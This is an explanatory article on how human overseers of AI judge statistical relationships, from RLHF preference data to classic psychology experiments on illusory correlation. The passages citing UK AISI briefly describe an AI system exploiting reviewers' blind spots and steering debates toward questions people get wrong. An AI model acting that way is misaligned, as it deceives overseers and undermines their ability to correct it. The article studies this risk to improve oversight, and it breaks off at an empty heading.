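# How well people can judge statistical relationships when they oversee AI systems

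## The relationships an overseer is asked to judge

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of rating, checking and auditing AI systems, including their training data, outputs and behaviour. An overseer is anyone who does any of this work. Much of it involves judging whether two things go together. A rater may need to know whether longer answers tend to be better, and an auditor may need to know whether one group of applicants gets more refusals than another. Covariation is the degree to which one thing is more or less common when another is present. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge covariation from examples, and have found that people make errors in fairly regular ways.

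In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgement enters at every stage of training an AI system to behave as people want. People curate the data and express the preferences that models learn from. They also audit the finished systems and monitor them in use. Covariation matters in at least three of these tasks.

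### Three oversight tasks

**Choosing between two responses.** A rater compares two answers from an AI assistant to a question about how to sleep better. One is a sentence of plain advice, and the other is a bulleted plan with headings. Few raters can check the medicine behind either answer, so they judge by what they can see. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this with the "lens model" of judgement, in which a reader cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and infers it from cues in the text. The accuracy of that inference depends on how well the rater judges which cues go with which qualities.

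**Checking a dataset or a stream of advice for bias.** Before a bank trains a model on old loan applications, an overseer might read through them to see whether applicants from one district are labeled "defaulted" more often than the rest. If a hiring tool recommends interviewing or rejecting candidates one at a time, a manager has to notice over time whether it rejects women more often than men with similar records.

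**Working out which feature a model relies on.** A model sorts photographs into cows and camels and is nearly always right. But nearly every cow in the photographs stands on grass, and nearly every camel stands on sand. The overseer wants to know whether the model's answer depends on the animal or the ground. The few photographs of cows on sand are more useful for this than hundreds of photographs of cows on grass.

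### How choices become training

Preference data records which of two AI responses a person chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step training process that uses this data. First, developers train a language model to respond to users' questions. Next, they collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, higher for the kinds of response that raters chose. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

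The middle step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Any feature that correlates with being chosen can therefore raise the score, whether or not the raters had it in mind, and later training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency.

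People no longer supply all of this signal, since preference labels can also come from other AI models or automatic checks. Lambert describes learning from human feedback as one part of a longer training process. But Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement".

### Counting whether two things go together

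The simplest tool for judging covariation is a contingency table, a two-by-two table that counts cases by whether each of two things is present or absent. An overseer with 100 answers from an AI assistant could use one to check whether bulleted lists go with good answers.

| | Good answer | Bad answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bulleted list | 60 (cell a) | 20 (cell b) | 80 |
| Has no list | 15 (cell c) | 5 (cell d) | 20 |

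The standard measure, ΔP ("delta P"), is the rate of the outcome when the feature is present minus its rate when the feature is absent:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Of the 80 answers with a list, 60 are good, and of the 20 without one, 15 are good, so the rate is 75% in both groups. The difference between the two rates, ΔP, is 0, so knowing whether an answer has a list doesn't help the overseer predict whether it is good.

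Yet "list and good" is the largest cell, three times the size of the next, because both features have high base rates. A base rate is how common something is overall. Here 80% of the answers have lists and 75% are good, so even if the two features were unrelated, they would appear together in 80% × 75% = 60% of the answers, which matches the 60 in the table.

A relationship can also be strong when cell a is small. Suppose that in another 100 answers, 6 with a list are good (cell a), 2 with a list are bad, 23 without a list are good and 69 without a list are bad. The rate of good answers is 75% with a list and 25% without, so ΔP is 0.5. An overseer needs all four cells to see the difference between these two sets of answers, and bad answers without a list are the easiest to overlook.

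Researchers can collect such counts from real preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, used a classifier to record, for every comparison, whether the chosen response was a list and whether the rejected one was. The classifier also recorded whether the question had asked for a list, which matters but is not captured in the four cells.

### Third factors, and what makes a correlation spurious

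A confounder is a third factor that influences or accompanies two others and so creates or hides a relationship between them. If users who ask for lists get them, and also tend to ask easier questions, answers with lists will tend to be better even if the format doesn't improve them.

Compar:IA, a French government website, shows users two anonymous AI responses to their prompt and asks which is better. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes. The model that wrote a response was an important confounder, because the models people prefer also tend to format more heavily. With length and the other measured features held constant, a response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 29.1% higher odds of winning. After also controlling for the model, the figure fell to 11.0%.

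The association was less robust for lists. One standard deviation more list items was associated with 16.8% higher odds when the analysis controlled for the model but included no other formatting features. Adding bold text, headers, emoji and code blocks reduced this to 6.6%. Adding length and language features reduced it to 1.7%, too little to distinguish from zero. Responses with many list items are usually also long and full of bold text, so an overseer who looked only at lists would credit them with the combined association of all these features.

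A third factor, the type of request, may have hidden a relationship in the same votes. Code blocks had almost no association with winning overall, but they were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning among coding requests and 6.1% lower odds among writing requests. The requests were sorted roughly, using keyword rules that nobody has validated on these data, but the split shows how opposite relationships can cancel out when votes are pooled.

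Three more terms describe what can go wrong when a model learns from such data. A spurious correlation is a relationship that holds in the data at hand but has no sound connection to the task, so it can fail elsewhere. Grass goes with cows in these photographs, but it wouldn't in photographs of cows on a beach. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on, as when it answers "cow" because it detects grass. Dataset bias is the wider term for a skew in what a dataset contains or in how its features and labels go together. A collection with hardly any camels has the first kind of skew, and one in which every camel stands on sand has the second.

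Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task and cannot be determined from counts alone. Grass and sand are good evidence for a model that has to guess where a photograph was taken, even though the contingency table would be the same for a task in which they are spurious.

Zilinskas and colleagues give two explanations for why people's votes favour answers with bulleted lists and bold text, and their data fit both. Formatting may sway people regardless of content, in which case correcting for it removes a bias. Or better models may organise their answers more clearly, in which case correcting for formatting discards real information about quality. To look for outside evidence, the researchers compared the rankings of models with seven capability benchmarks that do not depend on votes. The ranking corrected for formatting agreed slightly less well with each benchmark than the raw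 ranking did, but every difference was within the range of chance. More votes of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right. They conclude that only an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed could separate the two.

### Too few cases, and poor judgement of the cases at hand

An overseer can miss a relationship for two quite different reasons, and remedies for one may do nothing for the other.

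Sometimes an overseer sees too few cases to detect a relationship. Suppose that people choose the response with some feature, such as a friendly opening line, 55% of the time when the other response lacks it. A rater who makes 50 such comparisons would choose the response with the feature 27.5 times on average. If there were no preference, the count would average 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 (the square root of 50 × 0.5 × 0.5). The expected excess of 2.5 is less than one standard deviation. About one in five raters with the 55% preference would choose the response with the feature fewer than 25 times, and so seem to prefer responses without it.

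With 10,000 comparisons, the same preference gives 5,500 choices against 4,500. Chance alone would give 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the result is ten standard deviations above chance. Reaching two standard deviations takes about 400 comparisons. A single rater could not see this preference in 50 comparisons of their own, however careful or well trained, because 50 comparisons contain too little information to distinguish it from chance.

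Real raters often have far fewer than 50. Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models. The median participant held six conversations, with up to four responses to rate at the start of each. Participants differed consistently from one another in how much weight they gave to features such as length, but with so few conversations, each person's weights could only be estimated poorly. Information about the individual improved the accuracy of predicting held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of all the participants together.

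The other reason is that people can misjudge the cases they have. In the bulleted-list example, the overseer has all 100 answers, and the four counts give the exact rates. An overseer who concludes that answers with lists tend to be better has misweighed the evidence. This error comes from human judgment, so only experiments on people can establish how often it happens and in which direction.

Collecting more data or pooling many raters makes up for a shortage of cases. Either one helps with poor judgement only if the errors are random rather than consistently in one direction.

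### Systematic human error

A systematic error goes in the same direction each time, so it does not average out over more judgements or more judges. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and the majority decides. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the question misleads people, so that each is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the group more likely to be wrong, and the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

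UK AISI treats this as an open research problem. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda, which invites outside researchers to work on such questions, begins with a problem headed "Systematic human error". The agenda describes a training loop that uses people's preferences about a model's outputs as the training signal. AISI expects errors to enter this loop through people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It proposes studying remedies such as weighting raters by their confidence, pooling their answers and letting them discuss a case before they rate it. Pooling reduces random error well, but on its own it doesn't correct a bias that raters share.

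The agenda also covers auditors who look for rare misconduct by AI systems. The low base rate causes a different problem for them, because it is hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. UK AISI asks for ways to measure and reduce the resulting biases.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that known distortions of human judgement "contaminate the human feedback used to train production AI systems", and that researchers have rarely applied the psychology of those distortions to how people rate free text. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn, in *Confirmation Bias*, of systematic errors in scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to help people check models more capable than themselves.

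It is harder to say how much of the error in real oversight is systematic. Shi and colleagues had 416 people judge 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI agents. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of the items. They had picked tasks that AI models also found difficult, and many of the items required knowledge as much as weighing evidence. Overall accuracy also combines scattered errors with shared ones.

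The difference between random lapses and a consistent blind spot matters more when the AI system being overseen is under pressure to win approval. In a 2026 paper on using AI to automate safety research, UK AISI argues that such pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen when reviewers consistently miss the same kind of mistake, but not when their lapses are random.

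UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* formally models the human judge as a source of answers that an oversight procedure can consult. The procedure can correct for random noise by asking repeatedly, but if the answers to some questions are systematically wrong, it has to ask different questions. The proposal therefore assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. A commenter objected that ε can't be checked where there are no correct answers to compare with. The reply was that larger and more expert teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers, which give some idea of ε's size. Even a small ε is only partly reassuring, because an AI system trained to win arguments might steer towards the questions that people get wrong.

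## How people judge from examples whether two things go together

Psychologists study how people weigh evidence about whether two things go together by showing them sets of cases and asking what relationship they see. The experimenters create the cases, so they know the right answer and can see where people's judgements differ from it.

### The standard experiment

The experimenter chooses four cell counts, which fix the value of ΔP. The experimenter then makes a set of cases with those counts, such as a pack of cards that each show whether one patient has a certain symptom and a certain disease. Participants may see the cards one at a time, see them all at once, or get only the four totals. They then say whether the symptom and the disease are related, and often in which direction or how strongly. The experimenter compares these answers with ΔP, and changes the counts from one set to the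 next to see which cells affect the answers.

Jan Smedslund's *The Concept of Correlation in Adults* (1963) describes one of the first such experiments, which he ran with student nurses. He gave them a pack of 100 cards, each with a letter from A to E for a symptom and a letter from F to J for a diagnosis. He asked them to concentrate on symptom A and diagnosis F, look through the pack once, and form an impression of how useful the symptom was for the diagnosis. *"The Concept of Correlation in Adults" Comes of Age* (2020) reports that nearly all of them said the symptom went with the disease, although it was equally common in patients with and without the disease. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, a relationship that people report when the data show none or a much weaker one. Smedslund concluded that adults without statistical training tend to rely only on the cases where both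 things are present, to the extent that they reason statistically at all.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. Beyth-Marom (1982), in *Perception of correlation reexamined*, points out that the instructions asked whether A was a symptom to pay attention to when diagnosing F. That wording directs people to the patients who have both A and F, so the nurses may have answered the question as they understood it.

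Beyth-Marom then tested what people take the word "relationship" to mean. In the experiment, 273 volunteers read that researchers had found "a strong relationship" between two things and chose among five interpretations. Only about one in eight chose the one that compares two rates, as ΔP does. The other answers depended on the kind of thing involved. When the two things were a symptom and a disease, each either present or absent, about a third of the volunteers chose one of the narrowest readings, such as "many animals had both". When they were skin colour (light or dark) and temperature (high or low), fewer than 6% did. Most features that overseers look for are either present or absent, such as a bulleted list in an answer.

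Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues (1998), in *'Attentional Bias' in correlation judgments?*, repeated Smedslund's main experiment as a simulated medical diagnosis. Participants clearly told apart sets of patients that had different correlations but the same number of cases where both things were present (cell a), which they could not have done by looking only at that number.

### Four rules, applied to the same answers

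If people don't calculate ΔP, they must be doing something else with the cases. Mata (2016), in *Judgment of Covariation*, reviews decades of research and describes four basic rules, which run from the crudest to the correct one:

1. Look at cell a. If it is the largest cell, the two things go together. If it is the smallest, they tend to exclude each other.
2. Compare a with b. If the outcome usually occurs when the feature is present, the two go together.
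3. Compare the diagonals. Add the cases that fit a positive relationship (a + d) and see whether they outnumber the cases that contradict it (b + c).
4. Compare the conditional rates, a/(a + b) and c/(c + d). Their difference is ΔP.

The two sets of 100 AI answers from the previous section show how the rules can give different results. In the first set, the counts from a to d were 60, 20, 15 and 5, and lists were unrelated to quality. In the second set, the counts were 6, 2, 23 and 69, and answers with lists were much better.

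| Rule | First set (ΔP = 0) | Second set (ΔP = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell a | 60 is the largest: positive | 6 is neither largest nor smallest: no relationship |
| a against b | 60 against 20: positive | 6 against 2: positive |
| Diagonals | 65 against 35: positive | 75 against 25: positive |
| Conditional rates | 75% against 75%: no relationship | 75% against 25%: positive |

The first three rules all indicate a relationship in the first set, which has none. In the second set, two of those rules give the right answer. An overseer could therefore judge many datasets correctly with a bad rule and then fail on the next one. Mata describes such correct judgments as "right for the wrong reasons" and argues that this problem undermines several early studies, which took accurate answers as evidence of sound reasoning.

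The diagonals rule is the most defensible of the incorrect rules. It uses all four cells, and it correctly detects whether a relationship exists when one of the two things is present in exactly half the cases. The developmental psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget took it as the mark of mature reasoning in adolescents, and even Smedslund's summary defined correlation by the two diagonals. Herbert Jenkins and William Ward showed in 1965 that the rule can make unrelated things appear related when each is present in far more or far fewer than half the cases. They proposed comparing conditional rates instead.

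### How many people use each rule

To identify a person's rule, a researcher needs problems on which the rules give different answers. Shaklee and Tucker (1980) designed such a set in *A rule analysis of judgments of covariation between events*. One problem has counts of 2, 3, 6 and 9. The outcome occurs in 40% of the cases with the feature (2 of 5) and in 40% of those without it (6 of 15), so the two are unrelated. Someone who looks only at cell a, the number of cases with both the feature and the outcome, would judge the relationship negative because that cell is the smallest, while someone who compares the sums of the diagonals would judge it positive because 2 + 9 is more than 3 + 6.

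In their first experiment, 80 tenth-grade students each judged nine packs of picture cards, which showed things like healthy or sick plants and the food each plant had received. Students could look at the cards throughout. The problems had three levels, with three problems at each. Those at the first level could be solved with any of the rules, those at the second required using more than cell a, and those at the third required the conditional rates. Students passed a level if they got at least two of its three problems right.

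The pattern of passes fitted the diagonals rule for 41% of the students, the cell a rule for 17% and the conditional rates rule for 17%. The rest passed no level or fitted no pattern. The 41% may include students who compared cell a with cell b, because on these problems that rule produced the same pattern of passes as comparing the diagonals, as Beyth-Marom also notes.

A second experiment, with college students and better problems, distinguished between the two rules and compared two ways of asking the question. The share of students who answered as the correct rule predicts was 23.4% when the question drew attention to cells a and b, and 42.2% when it asked how likely the outcome was under each of the two conditions.

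The lowest figure comes from a 1986 replication of an experiment in which people had seemed impressively accurate. The replication used 12 problems designed so that each of four rules would produce a different pattern of answers. Only 3.1% of participants compared the conditional rates. The most common rule, which 38.1% used, was to compare a with b.

Estimates of how many people use the correct rule range from 3% to 42%, and the difference seems to depend largely on the problems, the wording and the display. Participants' interest in the answer also matters. In an experiment by Harkness, DeBono and Borgida that Mata describes, women judged which attributes went with a man's decisions to date someone. Those who expected to date him themselves used more complex rules, mostly the diagonals but also the conditional rates. Mata concludes that most people can use better rules but seldom do. A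 rater who has already made two hundred comparisons that day has less reason to make the effort than the women who expected to date the man.

### Why joint presence weighs most

Classifying people by the rule they use can miss that someone uses all four cells but gives them unequal weight. Wasserman, Dorner and Kao measured the weights in 1990 with pairs of problems that differed in a single cell. If a change in cell a moves people's judgements more than an equal change in cell d, people give cell a more weight. People gave the most weight to a, then b, then c, then d, and they gave the same order when the researchers asked them which cells mattered. Other experiments found that b and c had about equal weight, but a reliably had the most and d the least.

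McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007) report in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment* that even participants who said all four cells were equally important gave extra weight to cell a in their judgements. Kao and Wasserman found unequal weights again in 1993 using other methods. They wrote that such weights imply "nonnormative processes are at work", meaning that people depart from the correct calculation.

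*The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* (Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2020) collects several explanations for the order. The simplest is that people test an idea by looking at cases that have the properties that interest them. Cases in cell a have both properties, cases in b or c have one, and cases in d have neither. Cell b may come before c because people usually think from cause to effect, so a treated patient who stays ill surprises them more than an untreated patient who recovers.

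Another explanation is denominator neglect, the habit of noticing how often something happened and overlooking how often it could have happened. Cell a is the numerator in both the share of answers with lists that are good and the share of good answers that have lists. Cell d appears only in denominators, so it is the easiest to leave out.

Having to remember the examples makes the imbalance worse. Arkes and Harkness (1983), in *Estimates of Contingency Between Two Dichotomous Variables*, ran seven experiments on how people reach these judgements. Participants used rather complex rules when they didn't have to remember anything, but looking at cell a became the most common strategy when the load on memory increased. Participants also greatly overestimated very small cell counts. An overseer who reads answers one after another and forms an impression at the end faces the heavier memory load.

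### Frequent features and frequent outcomes

An overseer can predict the errors these habits cause. In the first set of answers, lists make no difference, but someone who compares a with b concludes that they help. If only 25% of the answers were good, with or without a list, lists would still make no difference, but the same person would conclude that they do harm.

A little algebra shows when each rule fails. Let N be the number of cases, p the share that have the feature and q the share that have the outcome. If the two are unrelated, then on average:

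a − b = N × p × (2q − 1)

(a + d) − (b + c) = N × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

For the rules to give the right answer, both differences should be zero. The first is positive whenever the outcome occurs in more than half the cases, and it grows as the feature becomes more common. The second is positive when the feature and the outcome are both common or both rare. In the first set of answers, p is 0.8, q is 0.75 and N is 100, so the differences are 40 and 30, even though ΔP is 0.

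Experiments have found such errors. Jenkins and Ward had people press one of two buttons in each of many trials, then judge how much control they had over scoring a point. Their judgements followed the number of points scored and were unrelated to how much control they actually had. As Mata recounts, Alloy and Abramson objected in 1979 that participants could also have pressed neither button, which never scored, so in a sense they did have control. When the choice was simply whether to press a button, people who had control judged it accurately, but people still made errors when they had no control or when money was at stake.

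Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues also found that when two things were uncorrelated, people's judgements of the relationship depended on how often the outcome occurred. A frequent feature has a similar effect, and Matute and colleagues (2019) found that the illusion of a relationship is especially strong when feature and outcome are both frequent. People may make such errors partly because they expect to find a relationship in an experiment. When Peterson (1980) made it clear to participants that the events might be unrelated, they recognised unrelated events more often.

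Preference data are partly protected from the effect of a frequent outcome because every comparison has one winner and one loser, so exactly half of all responses win. With q at 0.5, both differences above are zero whenever a feature is unrelated to winning. An overseer who counts how often responses with lists win and lose will get the direction of the relationship right, even if they ignore responses without lists. Ratings of single answers lack this protection, because if a capable model earns a thumbs-up on most of its answers, every common feature of its style will mostly appear alongside a thumbs-up.

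### Relationships inferred from base rates alone

People also report relationships between things they have never seen together. An overseer might learn from one report that most of a model's answers contain lists and from another that most of its answers are good. Neither report shows whether the answers with lists are the good ones, but the overseer may still infer that lists and quality go together. Psychologists call a relationship inferred from separate base rates a pseudocontingency.

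In *Pseudocontingencies*, Vogel, Ingendahl and McCaughey (2022) tested this with 50 participants and four invented diseases. For each disease, participants saw a list of 12 patients and whether each took medicine X or Y. They saw which patients had recovered only after going through all four diseases. For two of the diseases, the base rates were aligned, with medicine X and recovery both at 75% or both at 25%. For the other two, one rate was 75% and the other 25%.

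The researchers matched patients to outcomes so that anyone judging from the base rates would get the direction of the relationship wrong. The true ΔP was −0.33 (patients on X did worse) when the base rates were aligned and +0.33 when they were misaligned. Participants then estimated the chance of recovery with each medicine, and the difference between the two estimates was their perceived ΔP.

| Share taking X | Share recovering | True ΔP | Average perceived ΔP |
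|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | −0.33 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 25% | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 25% | +0.33 | −0.24 |
| 25% | 75% | +0.33 | −0.02 |

The perceived direction followed the base rates in all four cases, though only barely in the last. The diagonals rule can't explain this, because the two diagonals had equal totals for every disease. Unlike earlier experiments, this design also ruled out the possibility that participants relied on a pattern across diseases, such as recovery being more common wherever X was more common.

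A second experiment with 54 students replaced the medicines with two politicians' answers to a survey. The effect had the same direction but was smaller, and the statistical evidence was only moderate. The averages were 0.02 and 0.06 for aligned base rates and −0.12 and −0.02 for misaligned ones. Vogel and colleagues note from earlier work that the illusion also weakens when people see both things at once. It is therefore a greater risk for someone who reads summary figures than for someone who reads whole cases.

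Using base rates this way has some justification. If 9 of 12 patients take X and 9 of 12 recover, at least 6 of those who take X must have recovered. The lowest possible ΔP is then 6/9 − 3/3, or −0.33, and the highest is 9/9 − 0/3, or 1, so someone who knows only these base rates has some reason to guess that the relationship is positive. But the range is wide. If a model uses lists in 80% of its answers and gives good answers 75% of the time, ΔP could be anywhere from −0.31 to 0.94, and in the bulleted-list example it is 0.

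### The argument that people are right to favour cell a

McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that researchers have been too quick to treat the extra weight people give cell a as an error. The traditional view assumes that participants should only summarise the four counts. In everyday life, people more often use a few cases to decide whether a relationship exists in the wider world, and for that purpose some of the four kinds of case can be much more informative than others.

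Their worked example compares two hypotheses about things that each occur 10% of the time. Under one hypothesis the two are unrelated. Under the other they have a correlation of 0.5, which in this example is the same as a ΔP of 0.5. If they are unrelated, the chance of finding both in a given case is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the other three chances follow in the same way. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.045 to the chance of cells a and d and takes 0.045 from b and c. (The figure is half of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9), which is 0.09.)

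| Case | Chance if unrelated | Chance if correlated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present (a) | 0.01 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| Only the first (b) | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Only the second (c) | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Neither (d) | 0.81 | 0.855 | 1.06 |

The ratio measures how far one case should shift a person's belief. A joint presence is strong evidence of a correlation because it is 5.5 times more likely if the two things are correlated than if they are not. A joint absence is only 1.06 times more likely, because cases with neither thing are common either way. About 32 joint absences shift the odds as far as one joint presence. Cases of types b and c are evidence against a relationship, and their strength falls in between, so the order of informativeness matches the order that people use.

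McKenzie and Mikkelsen show that seeing two things present together is stronger evidence that they are related than seeing both absent, exactly when their base rates add up to less than 100%. They think this is usually the case, because people tend to have names for the rarer state of affairs. For example, most things aren't red, and most people don't have a fever. If so, giving more weight to joint presence would serve people well outside the laboratory.

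If people favor cases where both things are present because they sense that such cases are usually rare, they should stop when absence is rare. In the first of two experiments, 160 students learned that a genotype and a personality trait each occurred in either 10% or 90% of people. They then chose whether a person with both or a person with neither was better evidence of a relationship. When the genotype and trait were rare, 16% of students chose the person with neither, compared with 39% when they were common.

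In the second experiment, 306 participants judged either familiar or unfamiliar things. Half of the familiar group read school records that listed whether each student was emotionally disturbed and whether the student had dropped out. The other half read records with the labels reversed, which listed whether each student was emotionally healthy and whether the student had graduated. Most of the familiar group considered the disturbed student who dropped out better evidence of a relationship than the healthy student who graduated, even when the reversed labels put the dropout in cell d ("no" for both). The unfamiliar group judged genotypes and personality types, and mostly chose whichever case had "yes" for both.

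This is good evidence that people respond to rarity, though McKenzie and Mikkelsen don't claim that people calculate the ratios or come close to ideal reasoning. Participants may also have translated "not healthy and did not graduate" back into "disturbed and dropped out", and so treated cell d as cell a. In an earlier chapter, *Judgment and Decision Making*, McKenzie (2005) argues more generally that many apparent errors in experiments come from assumptions that suit the world people normally live in.

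The argument supports weighting cell a more heavily than cell d, but it doesn't justify the cell a rule, which ignores cells b and c. In the worked example, b and c are each much more informative than d.

### When favouring cell a helps an overseer

The 100% rule lets an overseer check whether the habit suits a particular task, and it often does when the overseer is looking for a rare fault. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 answers from an AI assistant, of which 50 are about law and 20 contain an invented citation. If the two were unrelated, the auditor would expect only one legal answer with an invented citation. If there are 10, the rate is 20% among legal answers and about 1% among the rest. The auditor doesn't need an exact count of the sound answers on other subjects, because ΔP would still be about 0.19 if there were 1,940 of them instead of 940. The auditor does need to count the 40 sound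 legal answers, because without them the rate among legal answers would look like 100%.

Arkes and Harkness found that people greatly overestimate small counts. The most informative cell in this audit has a small count, so an auditor who relies on memory may overestimate it. The auditor should instead record the ten cases as they turn up.

The bulleted-list table, by contrast, concerns a common feature of style, and its base rates of 80% and 75% add up to 155%. The same calculation, again comparing a correlation of 0.5 with no relationship, gives ratios of 1.14 for a good answer with a list (a), 0.57 for a bad answer with one (b), 0.42 for a good answer without one (c) and 2.73 for a bad answer without one (d). From most to least informative, the order is d, c, b, a, the exact reverse of how people usually weight them. Across all 100 answers, the evidence favours no relationship over a correlation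 of 0.5 by about 70,000 to 1. An overseer who was impressed by the 60 good answers with lists would have given most weight to the least informative cases.

Familiarity with the model might help, since people adjust when they know that absence is rare. But the students who had just learned that a genotype and a trait were common still mostly preferred the case where both were present. An overseer who has recently noticed how often a model uses lists may do the same.

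In a third situation, the fault is rare and the suspected feature is common. If 10% of answers contain a factual error and 80% have a list, most errors will occur in answers with lists even if the two are unrelated. The base rates add up to only 90%, so a joint presence is still slightly stronger evidence than a joint absence, but both are weak. An error in an answer with a list is only 1.15 times as likely if the correlation is 0.1 as it is if there is no relationship. An error in an answer without a list is 2.5 times as likely if there is no relationship as it is if the correlation is 0.1. An auditor who suspects the lists therefore learns most from cell c, the errors in answers without lists.

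## How expectations and third factors mislead the judgement

An auditor's suspicion that lists cause errors can change what the auditor sees in the data. Experimenters often avoid this problem by using invented diseases, or letters that stand for symptoms, because nobody has an opinion about them. Overseers usually do have opinions about the things they compare, such as whether citations make an answer more reliable.

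### Illusory correlations in psychological tests

In the 1960s many clinical psychologists used the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws human figures and the psychologist looks for signs of personality in the drawings. Studies had repeatedly failed to confirm many of these signs. In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman investigated them, first by asking clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015, *Illusory Correlation*). The clinicians largely agreed, with 91% linking unusual eyes to suspiciousness and 82% linking a large or emphasised head to intelligence.

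The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each paired with two statements about the person who drew it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans assigned the statements at random, so the drawings contained no evidence for any of the signs. The students still reported the same relationships as the clinicians. They had no patients to learn from, so they probably relied on everyday associations, such as the one between wide eyes and wariness, and the clinicians may have done the same.

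In 1969 the Chapmans studied the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. At the time, psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder, and most clinicians believed that certain responses, such as seeing feminine clothing, were signs of it. Students again reported the same signs as the clinicians, even though the materials they were shown had no correlation between those responses and homosexuality.

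According to the Wikipedia article *Rorschach test*, the Chapmans also made a set of cards with a negative relationship, in which homosexual patients never gave any of the five supposed signs. Students still reported a strong positive relationship. Giving too much weight to cases where both things are present can't explain this result, because there were no such cases.

Training may not prevent these errors. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham on the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire with scales such as "Depression". Participants studied scale names paired with descriptions of behaviour, and each description appeared equally often with every scale. Undergraduates still reported relationships for 6 of the 10 descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for 9.

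Fear can have a similar effect. In 1989 Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed women pictures of snakes or spiders, mixed with pictures of mushrooms and flowers. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each picture, in the same proportions for every kind of picture. Women who strongly feared the animals overestimated how often a shock had followed the pictures of them. An overseer worried about a particular harm might similarly overestimate how often it occurs.

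### How strong a correlation must be before people notice it

Overseers often compare quantities, such as the length of an answer and its score. The usual measure of the relationship between two quantities is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 when all the points lie on a sloping line.

Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982), in *Informal covariation assessment*, compared judgements that people base on data with judgements that they base on theory. In one condition, participants briefly studied ten pairs of numbers about which they could have no theory. They said whether the relationship was positive or negative and marked its strength on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 100 (perfect relationship). Well, Boyce and colleagues (1988), in *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of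 continuous variables*, report that the estimates varied widely but that the averages roughly followed a formula:

rating = 100 × (1 − √(1 − r²))

This gives a rating of 8 for a correlation of 0.4, 20 for 0.6 and 40 for 0.8. The average rating reached the middle of the scale only at a correlation of about 0.85.

Such low ratings can make statistical sense, even though they make people seem blind to all but the strongest relationships. The formula 1 − √(1 − r²) gives the share by which the typical error shrinks when someone predicts one quantity from another with the best straight line instead of always guessing the average. A correlation of 0.4 removes only about 8% of the error, so a rating of 8 is defensible. Well and colleagues cite a related objection by Crocker, that it is not obvious people's ratings should match r.

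Well and colleagues tested whether people know more about a relationship than their ratings show. They gave 40 students the commuting distance and work efficiency of 60 employees at each of three companies. Half the students only looked at the pairs of numbers, while the other half also predicted the efficiency of the last 30 employees at each company from their commuting distance. The slope in the table is the change in predicted efficiency for each extra unit of distance.

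| True correlation | Average rating, students who only looked | Average rating, students who predicted | Slope of the predictions | Best possible slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 29 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 42 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 61 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Students who only looked gave nearly the same average rating to correlations of 0.1 and 0.6. But students who made predictions adjusted them by about the right amount as the distance changed. They had learned the relationship but could not express it well as a rating of strength. The ratings for the weakest correlation are far higher than Jennings and colleagues' formula would give, so a single rating means little by itself. An overseer might judge the relationship between answer length and score better by predicting the scores of a short answer and a long one than by rating the strength of the relationship.

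People do better in some respects when they judge relationships from theory. *Difficulties in assessing variance, covariance, and correlation*, a teaching page from Queen Mary University of London, describes experiments in which people judged relationships between things like habits, attitudes and measures of honesty without seeing any data. They correctly identified which relationships were positive and which were stronger, but people can do this and still overestimate the strength of every relationship.

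### How far a belief shifts an estimate

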